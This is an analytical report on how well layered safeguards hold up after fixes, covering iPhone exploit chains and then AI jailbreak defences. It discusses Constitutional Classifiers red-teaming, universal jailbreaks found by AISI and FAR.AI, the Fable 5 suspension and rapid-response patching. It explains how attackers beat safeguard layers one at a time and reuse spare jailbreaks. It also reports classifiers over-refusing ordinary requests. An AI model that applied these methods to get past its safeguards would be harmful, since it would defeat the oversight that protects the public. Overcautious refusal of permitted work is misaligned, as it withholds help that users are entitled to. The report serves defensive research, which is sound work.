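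The lack of confirmed attacks on protected phones is weak evidence. Some traces of DarkSword are short-lived, and a restart or an update can erase them. iVerify's researchers knew of no warning from Apple to the owners of the infected phones they had found. An attacker with a chain for the iPhone 17 would also have good reason to use it rarely.

### What a whole-chain rebuild is worth

The first section's model gives an estimate of this effect, again for a three-link chain that works for four months before a patch breaks it and takes a month per link to rebuild. Apple claims that MIE makes attackers rebuild all three links where they used to replace one, but says only that this happens "often". If a share p of patches forces a full rebuild, the average rebuild takes 1 + 2p months, and the chain works 4 / (5 + 2p) of the time.

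| What a patch forces | Time per link | Share of time the chain works | Days lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new link | 1 month | 80% | 73 |
| A full rebuild half the time | 1 month | 67% | about 122 |
| A full rebuild every time | 1 month | 57% | about 156 |
| One new link | 6 days | 95% | about 17 |
| A full rebuild every time | 6 days | 87% | about 48 |

If each link takes a month to replace, the loss of interchangeability gives the defender up to 83 extra days a year with no extra patches. It also means more work for the attacker, who would have to build nine new exploits a year to keep up with three patches if every patch ruins the whole chain, compared with three if links are interchangeable.

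Spare exploits are also much less useful when they can't be swapped between chains. Suppose an attacker has two exploits for each of three links, and two of the six break at random before the attacker can replace either. If the exploits for each link are interchangeable, the attacker has no working chain only when both broken exploits were for the same link, which has a 1 in 5 chance. If the six exploits form two separate chains whose parts can't be mixed, the attacker has no working chain when each chain loses an exploit, which has a 3 in 5 chance.

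The last two rows use Calif's six days. A full rebuild still takes the attacker nearly three times as many days as a single link, but the defender gains only about 31 days a year from MIE, down from 83. An attacker who rebuilt everything at that speed would do better than one who needed a month for a single link.

Six days per link is probably too low an estimate for a phone, because it leaves out the time spent finding the flaws and is based on the link that a remote attacker reaches last. If an attacker can find and exploit each new flaw in less than ten days, rebuilding a whole chain takes less than the month that one link used to take.

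## Constitutional Classifiers: several layers of safeguard around one AI model

An AI model that can help a chemistry student could also help someone make a chemical weapon. Companies that run such models therefore put several layers of safeguards between users and dangerous answers. An attacker has to get past every layer, much as taking over a phone requires both a renderer exploit and a sandbox escape. How much a fix to one layer sets the attacker back depends mostly on whether they can beat the layers one at a time.

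### The layers

The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak here is a way of presenting a request so that the model answers it anyway, not the removal of Apple's restrictions from an iPhone. Safety teams worry most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests as an unrestricted model would.

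Other layers sit outside the model. An input classifier is a separate model that reads each request and blocks harmful ones, and an output classifier does the same with the answers. Companies can also review conversations afterwards and ban accounts.

The best-documented design of this kind comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes how the company trained both classifiers from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is allowed. A language model writes many example questions and answers for each rule, and the classifiers learn from them. To cover a new type of harm, the company changes the rules and generates new examples. The output classifier judges an answer while the model is still writing it, and can stop it partway through. The input classifier also learns to block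 requests that try to set up a way around the output classifier.

### Ten questions and 4,720 hours

Anthropic then paid people to try to break a prototype. It invited 405 red teamers through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and 183 actively took part over two months. They had to find one method that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten questions they were given about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report and paid $95,000 in total.

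None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine reports answered more than six of them. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

The study's abstract and a figure caption put the effort at 3,000 hours, while its detailed estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The smaller figure is presumably the lower end of that interval, rounded down to be cautious. The researchers based both figures on usage logs, which they calibrated against the participants' own reports of their hours. Those reports may be too high.

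One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but a programming error let the system send up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) before it stopped. The participants had found a fault in the connection between two working parts, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product. Anthropic later built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation. In an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% with them. But red teamers had not spent thousands of hours attacking this version, as they had with the prototype, so its robustness was less certain.

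Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for a universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on some of the questions would also have shown worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because they were concerned about non-experts, who can't check the answers and need reliable, detailed help with nearly every step. Willison's point is stronger for experts, who may need help with only one step.

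### What each layer added

The researchers also ran a random sample of the red teamers' queries against versions of the system with fewer layers. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Safeguards | Queries that got a harmful answer | Share of the remaining successes that the new layer stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 16% | |
| Refusal training | about 14% | 1 in 8 |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | 6 in 7 |
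| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 3 in 4 |

Even the model without safeguards gave a harmful answer to only 16% of the queries. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the red teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. If so, disguising a question can make a harmful answer less likely even when the question gets past the classifiers.

Refusal training did little here, but these people were trying to get around it, and it probably stops many casual requests. The table doesn't show whether the two classifiers fail independently, because the researchers give no figure for the output classifier alone. If the output classifier would have stopped three-quarters of the queries whether or not the input classifier had caught them, the failures are independent. If it would have stopped nearly all of them, the queries that get past the input classifier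 are also the hardest for the output classifier to catch.

### The public test of February 2025

Anthropic opened a second test to anyone for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's to be borderline universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

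This doesn't necessarily contradict the first result. If the prototype had been as easy to break as the public version, at one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the 4,720 hours spent on it would have produced an average of 1.3 universal jailbreaks, and none about 28% of the time. The prototype was probably harder to break, given how much it refused, but the hours alone aren't enough evidence to establish that.

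Anthropic gives two reasons why the test was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in real use it could have updated them when it saw a weakness. The second reason is weaker if such fixes are slow.

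### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's next design replaced the input classifier with one that reads the request and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the question. Anthropic then reduced the computation needed by adding a probe, a small calculation on the guarded model's internal signals that screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones (about 5.5%) to a full classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports red-teaming results for four versions. A serious break is an attack that got at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give on more than five of the eight questions.

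| Version | Attempts | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks found in the programme | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | None | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% |

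The last version, built for real use, had one serious break in 1,736 hours of red teaming. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a computing overhead of about 1%. In the table, this version looks almost four times as robust as the first, but one break is very little data. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one break or none about 12% of the time. At the third version's rate, the chance is nearly 50%, so the results can't show which of the last two versions is more robust.

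Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. A finding of no universal jailbreaks therefore depends heavily on who did the testing.

The 27 hours in the first row is the closest figure here to a replacement time, against a median of 22 days for the exploits in RAND's stockpile. But the 27-hour figure includes only people who succeeded, and they had target questions and a grading system to work with.

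### Layers in current use

The newest models have more layers and stricter ones. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and a filter moved a journalist to a weaker model when he asked "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The question got a normal answer within days. The refusal rates in the table come from older models and are probably a poor guide to Fable 5. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that the filters became stricter because Anthropic no longer gives an assurance that its models can't help a sophisticated user much. Anthropic had aimed its 2025 safeguards mainly at novices trying to recreate known biological weapons, because it thought the models of that time could not give sophisticated users much help.

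Some newer layers act after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Claude writes a short safety assessment of each conversation. At a 1% false alarm rate, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures leave out harmful conversations that both miss. A jailbreak that works on Claude might also make its assessment wrong, although the method has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Another layer, in testing since November 2026, looks for patterns across many requests, since each may look harmless alone (Help Net Security, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, 2026).

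A layer protects only the traffic it runs on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for these chats for 11 months. Anthropic also deliberately exempts some users from its classifiers, under the safeguards plan it published in May 2025. Refusal training also doesn't reliably improve from one model to the next. In November 2026, OpenAI said it had adjusted when two new models refuse high-risk requests, after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse (thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

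FAR.AI, an outside safety research organisation, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that less than $300 was enough to break either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, but that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. An attacker whose jailbreak stops working on one model can therefore switch to a less protected one, as long as that model has the knowledge the attacker needs.

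### Harm that takes many steps

Getting one dangerous answer does not by itself cause harm. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues model a scientific process with N steps, all of which must succeed. Someone who has a fully detailed answer completes a step with probability 0.95. With half the detail the probability is 0.5, and with less it is 0.05. These probabilities include whatever the person has to do outside the conversation, which the appendix does not model separately.

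For the guarded model, they start from their most successful red teamer, who got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. They assume that each step yields a detailed answer with probability 0.6 and a partial one with probability 0.4. The chance that all ten steps of a process come out detailed is then 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%. But a partial answer is sometimes enough, so the chance of completing the process is higher:

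chance per step = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

chance for ten steps = 0.77^10 ≈ 7%

Without safeguards, the chance of completing all ten steps would be 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the classifiers make success about eight times less likely. The advantage grows with every step. At 50 steps, Sharma and colleagues report a reduction of about five orders of magnitude, although the formula gives a factor of about 36,000, or 4.6 orders of magnitude.

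They call the model illustrative and think 0.6 overstates what attackers can do. That figure reflects the best of more than a hundred participants, who had feedback on their answers. Many high-scoring answers were also long and general, and would have helped less than their scores suggest. But attackers can ask again. If someone could recognise every partial answer and retry each one once, independently, the chance for ten steps would rise from 7% to 27%.

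The independence assumption matters much more than any of this, because a universal jailbreak works on every step at once. The last column below keeps the 0.6 but assumes that one method gets either detailed answers for all the steps or partial answers for all of them.

| Steps | No safeguards | Safeguards, each step independent | Safeguards, all steps open together or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
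| 1 | 95% | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 36% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 4.6% |

In the last column, the safeguards prevent about 40% of the successes no matter how long the process is. The large reduction at 50 steps comes entirely from treating every step as a new obstacle.

The red-teaming results lie somewhere between the two columns. A single report often answered several questions, so the steps were not independent. But more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so some steps stay blocked even when others are breached. This variation helps the defender. If six steps reliably give detailed answers and four reliably give partial ones, the chance of completing all ten is 4.6%, compared with 7% for ten equally difficult steps with the same average.

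A universal jailbreak may not restore the model's full abilities either. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on a set of difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. They are not very reassured by this, because the gap between the two suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that lower the score even less.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

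One general objection to multiplying many probabilities like this is what Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, called the multiple-stage fallacy. He used the term in a critique of the statistician Nate Silver, which *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (jefftk, 2016) quotes at length. Silver listed six things Donald Trump needed to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, or 1.6% overall. After Trump had done four of them, Silver's method would have given him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74% (*The multiple stage fallacy*).

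Yudkowsky's main complaint is that each probability should assume that all the earlier stages succeeded. Success at four stages is evidence about the candidate, so the chance at the fifth should go up. He also complains that people hesitate to use high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes him as saying that this reluctance lets you drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero by splitting it into more stages.

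The first complaint applies to the N-step model. Suppose that one attacker in ten has a universal jailbreak that gets a detailed answer every time, and that the others get one 56% of the time. The average is 60% per step. But an attacker who has got nine detailed answers in a row almost certainly has the universal jailbreak, so the chance of a tenth is 98%. The chance of getting all ten is about 10%, compared with 0.6% under the N-step model.

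Multiplying the probabilities is correct, because the probability that several things all happen is the product of their conditional probabilities. A process that needs ten successes is harder than one that needs two. The objection is to the numbers people put in. Sharma and colleagues got their 0.6 from an experiment rather than picking a low figure out of caution, but they measured it as an average over questions and then used it as the chance of success at each step given success at all the others. Their result is reasonable for attackers who need a new trick for each question, but far too optimistic once somebody has a universal jailbreak.

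### When costs multiply and when they add

Suppose a model has three layers of safeguards and each lets through one try in 100. If the layers fail independently and an attacker has to beat all three in the same try by chance, success takes about 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, tries. If the attacker can work on each layer separately, it takes about 100 tries per layer, or 300 in total.

At the pace of the public test, about 81 interactions per hour of work, these numbers translate into very different amounts of time.

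| How the attacker must beat the layers | Tries for the first success | Working time | Further tries after one layer is fixed | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three together, by chance | 1,000,000 | about 12,300 hours | 1,000,000 | about 12,300 hours |
| Each one alone | 300 | under 4 hours | about 100 | just over 1 hour |

The attacker in the first row needs more than six years of full-time work for each success, on the harsh assumption that they learn nothing from the first one. An attacker who knows what got past the two unchanged layers, and can keep using it, needs only 100 more tries to get past the third, as in the second row. Multiplying the tries needed may therefore protect a model well against the first break but badly against the next, unless a new way past the patched layer interferes with the old ways past the others. MIE raises the same issue of whether attackers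 can reuse the rest of a chain after a patch, and Apple expects that they will have to replace all of it.

Layers that make the same mistakes give less protection than either row shows. In the extreme case, whatever gets past one gets past all three, and 100 tries are enough for the first success. For the 2026 design, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and the full classifier were less closely correlated than those of two full classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked much better than combining two classifiers. Adding a different kind of layer seems to help more than adding another of the same kind.

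*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (smallsilo, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have beaten layered pipelines one layer at a time. The red-teaming figures also suggest that real attackers do much better than chance. The one serious break of the 2026 system took 30 hours, or about 3,400 attempts at the programme's average pace of 114 an hour. That is many more than 300 but far fewer than a million. Less demanding attacks take fewer attempts still. Gray Swan, which sells red teaming, puts the chance that one attempt breaks the chemical-weapons safeguards at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Such a break is probably much less than a universal jailbreak, so these figures aren't comparable with the 3,400.

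Account bans hinder the attacker who needs a million tries far more than the one who needs 300. If a company bans an account after ten blocked tries, the first attacker goes through about 100,000 accounts and the second goes through 30. After a fix, the second attacker needs ten more accounts. The classifier that blocks the jailbreak reported in Fable 5 "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*) is a fix for one technique. Such a fix can work very well against that technique and still delay the second attacker by only about an hour.

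## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5: what happened after a jailbreak was fixed

The previous section estimated that fixing one jailbreak may delay a capable attacker by only about an hour, if their methods for getting past the other layers still work. Two cases from 2026 allow a partial check of this estimate. In June, Amazon researchers got past a safeguard of Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw the model for almost three weeks before returning it with a fix. Around the same time, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, broke OpenAI's safeguards, reported how, and broke them again after the repairs. The first case has good dates for the fix, but the AISI case is better evidence of how long a fix lasts.

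### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026. On the same day it released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, but only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. In the month before the release, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that its own teams, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.

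On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) clarified the reason for the order. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier against this behaviour, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

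The technique therefore worked on the public model for about three days. Anthropic then had up to 18 days to build and test the fix while the model was unavailable, so nobody could use the technique during that time. Software makers can rarely withdraw a product while they fix it. Google patched the V8 flaw within four days in 2020, but the exploit kept working until then. The new classifier also runs on Anthropic's side, so it covered every user at once, as WhatsApp's server changes did.

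### How serious was the technique?

Anthropic thinks the Amazon technique was a minor jailbreak. It found that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it thinks the technique got into that margin but not past it.

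If that is right, an attacker who lost the technique had a replacement before the fix, because another model could find the same flaws. Fable 5 even passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which is one of those models.

The government's view is only available second-hand. Anthropic says the order cited national security without details, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment applies to the old safeguards too, the suspension looks out of proportion, though officials may have worried less about the flaws in the report than about what else the technique could unlock.

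Outsiders have been more cautious than Anthropic. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) calls the finding an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", but also argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk areas are dangerous. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. The paper points out that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and have a reason to understate them. This concern applies here because Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself, although Amazon took part in the review.

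Anthropic also disputed a separate claim by a person known for jailbreaks, who said soon after the launch that they had broken Fable 5. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that the method had not got past the classifiers, that some of the published answers did not come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general public information.

Arguments like these are hard to settle without a common scale, so Anthropic has drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that scores zero for taking an attacker beyond existing tools gets the lowest of five levels, whatever its other scores. The Amazon technique would presumably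 get that level.

The first score can also fall over time without any fix, once ordinary tools can find the same flaws. Anthropic gives the example of an imaginary jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

### What the fix cost users

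The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic hasn't said how many more. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, from The Decoder, notes that users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, before the suspension, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100%.

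A stricter classifier blocks some requests from honest users, because a developer looking for flaws in their own code can look much like an attacker looking for flaws in someone else's. Software patches rarely have this drawback, since a patch for a memory error removes a mistake that no user needed. The classifier affects honest users for as long as it runs, and a second fix blocks more of their requests. Browser makers fix far more than ten flaws a year. If ten classifier fixes each blocked another 0.5% of harmless coding requests, Fable 5 would turn away one such request in 20.

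Anthropic can recover some of this loss later, though loosening a safeguard seems to take about as long as tightening one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind a different classifier and retraining it to allow more harmless biology questions.

### Did the fix hold?

The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for altered versions, which matter more to an attacker who has just lost the original. Attackers can get past an incomplete software patch by altering the original exploit, and the same problem seems common with jailbreak fixes. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote new versions of public jailbreaks because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording.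 They say the underlying mechanism still transfers.

They ran their own tests in the week of 13 July, less than two weeks after Fable 5 returned, and found no universal jailbreak for it. This is good news for Anthropic but little evidence about the new classifier, because they found none for the older Opus 4.8 either. They also counted only methods that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area, so they would have missed a small variation on Amazon's technique. It is therefore unclear how long the fix held, and whether anyone who got past it started from Amazon's method.

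Better evidence may come from Anthropic's reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay, which probably limits how many people will spend weeks on it.

### Finding, fixing and finding again at OpenAI

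In spring 2026, AISI's red team tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model. In six hours, it developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem. Six hours is therefore a good figure for developing the first jailbreak, but there is no figure for breaking the updated safeguards.

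OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the next model after GPT-5.5, describes several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI then improved the system. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. They worked for long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. By the launch in July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

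From the second round on, OpenAI's account is almost a measurement of how long it takes to replace a patched jailbreak, because the same attackers faced a system that OpenAI had just repaired. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of rounds, the time for each, or whether later jailbreaks reused parts of earlier ones. Some rounds may also have taken much longer, since OpenAI says only "often". The account does show that no repair kept AISI out for a whole round.

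AISI had several advantages over a real attacker. It could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, and immediately saw how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Its red team has also done this work for years. Most criminals would need much longer, and many would probably give up.

OpenAI's own search shows how well a fix can work against one attack. It spent over 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time, or about 80 years on a single chip, looking for universal jailbreaks automatically. It tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks:

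| Setting | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, against the safeguards at the time | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

This jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, unlike the two that Cunningham and colleagues measured on Claude. The fix stopped this attack completely, but AISI's experience suggests that other attacks remained to be found.

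OpenAI also gave four private red-teaming organisations access from 3 June, and says it dealt with all their findings before the launch. It has worked with such groups over many launches, and writes that they build up techniques over time instead of starting from scratch with each model. This helps a defender who wants thorough tests, but real attackers can presumably carry their techniques over to each new model too.

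OpenAI says it worries less about jailbreaks that work on only one task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and the attacker's effort would grow exponentially if each exchange needed its own jailbreak. But as with layers of safeguards, if the attacker can keep each success, the time for each jailbreak is added rather than multiplied, so 100 exchanges at six hours each would take 600 hours. The argument also fails once somebody has a universal jailbreak, as AISI did.

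AISI had done similar work on earlier systems. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, has said that the team found, reported and helped fix several attacks on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. He did not say how much time passed between a fix and the next attack.

### What a first jailbreak costs

Nearly all the available figures measure the time or money needed to break a model for the first time. AISI's team needed minutes for older models and several hours for newer ones, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The most detailed comparison is in Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks*, which covers two models released six months apart.

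| Tester | Model | Cost of the first universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | The earlier of the two models | about 10 minutes |
| AISI | The later of the two models | over 7 hours |
| AISI | GPT-5.5, cyber requests | about 6 hours |
| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5 | about $58 |
| FAR.AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | about $278 |
| FAR.AI | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; probably over $14,000 |

The time needed to break a single model can vary widely by topic, which the averages don't show. Davies describes a model that his team broke in about five hours on biological misuse but in only about ten minutes on other harmful requests, because the developer had focused on biology. He also says that his team has jailbroken every model it has tried to test, and that attackers improve whenever defenders do. The attackers' improvement may explain why GPT-5.5 took no longer to break than the later model in his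 talk, although the requests may also have differed.

FAR.AI's $14,000 estimate seems high next to AISI's results, but the two describe different attackers. AISI also broke GPT-5.6 Sol, often within hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the top salary for most of AISI's staff at about $195,000 a year, or roughly $100 an hour, so four people working for six hours would cost $2,400 in wages. Timm and colleagues automatically combined a fixed collection of 67 building blocks, most of them public, and left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's tools, not what anyone would pay for one. AISI had better methods and more information, and the $2,400 excludes the years it took to train those four people.

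### Why these are not replacement costs

Replacement time starts when a fix goes live, while the figures in the table start with a model testers have not yet broken. Replacement time can be shorter or longer than those figures. An attacker who has just lost a jailbreak knows the target well and may need to change very little, but the target now has a classifier trained against the attacker's last method.

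The ten minutes in the table also exclude the time it took to find the attack. Davies says his team used a public attack it already knew, which this report calls a spare. The later model had presumably blocked that attack, and the team had to work out a new one. So some of the rise from ten minutes to seven hours comes from having to build a replacement instead of using a spare.

FAR.AI's data give a better idea of how many spare jailbreaks an attacker could have. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations on each model and found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 worked on Grok and 231 of 500 on Gemini. The $58 for Grok is the average cost of finding one jailbreak, but an attacker who had run the whole random search would still have 62 others after losing one, so blocking them one by one would be nearly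 useless.

However, the experts' combinations relied on a small set of effective building blocks. Fixing a shared block could remove many jailbreaks at once, just as Apple's stricter sandbox removed a whole attack route for NSO. The kind of fix a developer makes therefore probably matters more than the number of fixes.

Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, so that weakness seems to be gone, at least for FAR.AI's methods. In the other four areas, they found about as many as before or more, so the improvement in biology would not have hindered an attacker with other aims.

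### Rapid response

Developers can't prevent every jailbreak, but they can try to block new ones quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) proposes doing this by having a language model write many jailbreaks similar to a few examples of a new one, then training a classifier to block them all. With one example of each type of jailbreak, the best version cut the success rate of jailbreaks much like the examples more than 240-fold, and that of less similar variants more than 15-fold.

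The second number is more relevant here because an attacker whose jailbreak stops working will modify it. If half of tries used to work, a 15-fold cut in the success rate leaves about one success in 30 tries, which delays the attacker only briefly unless the company bans accounts quickly.

Developers now organise their response in a similar way, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says whether it uses this method. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock, and promises to begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. OpenAI has a rapid response team that reproduces a reported jailbreak, blocks it and tests again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google has declined to set up a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, on the grounds that fixes require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, because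 some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

A quick fix also requires someone to read the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the maker of Grok a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

The first section's model shows what difference speed could make. U is now the time a new jailbreak works before the company finds and blocks it, and R is the time the attacker needs for the next one. The table takes three values for R from first breaks and converts them to eight-hour working days. They are AISI's six hours, rounded up to one day, and the 27 and 100 hours that Anthropic's red teamers needed against two versions of its classifiers. Each cell gives the share of time the attacker has a working jailbreak.

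| Time until the company blocks a jailbreak | R = 1 day | R = 3.4 days | R = 12.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 23% | 7% |
| 7 days | 88% | 67% | 36% |
| 18 days, as with Fable 5 | 95% | 84% | 59% |

A company that takes 18 days to block a jailbreak, and leaves the model running in the meantime, does little to slow an attacker as good as AISI's team. Blocking each jailbreak within a day would halve the time that attacker has a working one, and would leave almost none to an attacker who needs 12.5 days to find a replacement. But that day has to include detection, and an attacker who uses a jailbreak sparingly may go unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic now keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, which suggests that it does not expect to catch them all within a day.

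Every value of R in the table is a stand-in, because there seems to be no published figure for the time from a fix to the next jailbreak on the same model. Companies usually don't disclose even how long they take to fix a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to publish this time for each model, along with how often people find jailbreaks and how severe they are. Outsiders could estimate U from those figures, but to estimate R they would also need the date of each successful attack and a record of which earlier jailbreak it replaced.

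## A modelled misuse attempt: safeguards, patches and the work outside the conversation

A developer can work out how much a delay would matter even if no one has measured how long attackers take to replace a jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could do this for its own AI assistant. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This developer wants to show that its assistant does not raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a set threshold.

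The developer is worried about novices with little experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt means more than two weeks of work towards causing large-scale harm. The novice has to get past refusal training, an input classifier, an output classifier and identity checks. The developer bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice. Every 24 hours it updates the assistant and the classifiers using the jailbreaks it has learned about.

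### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

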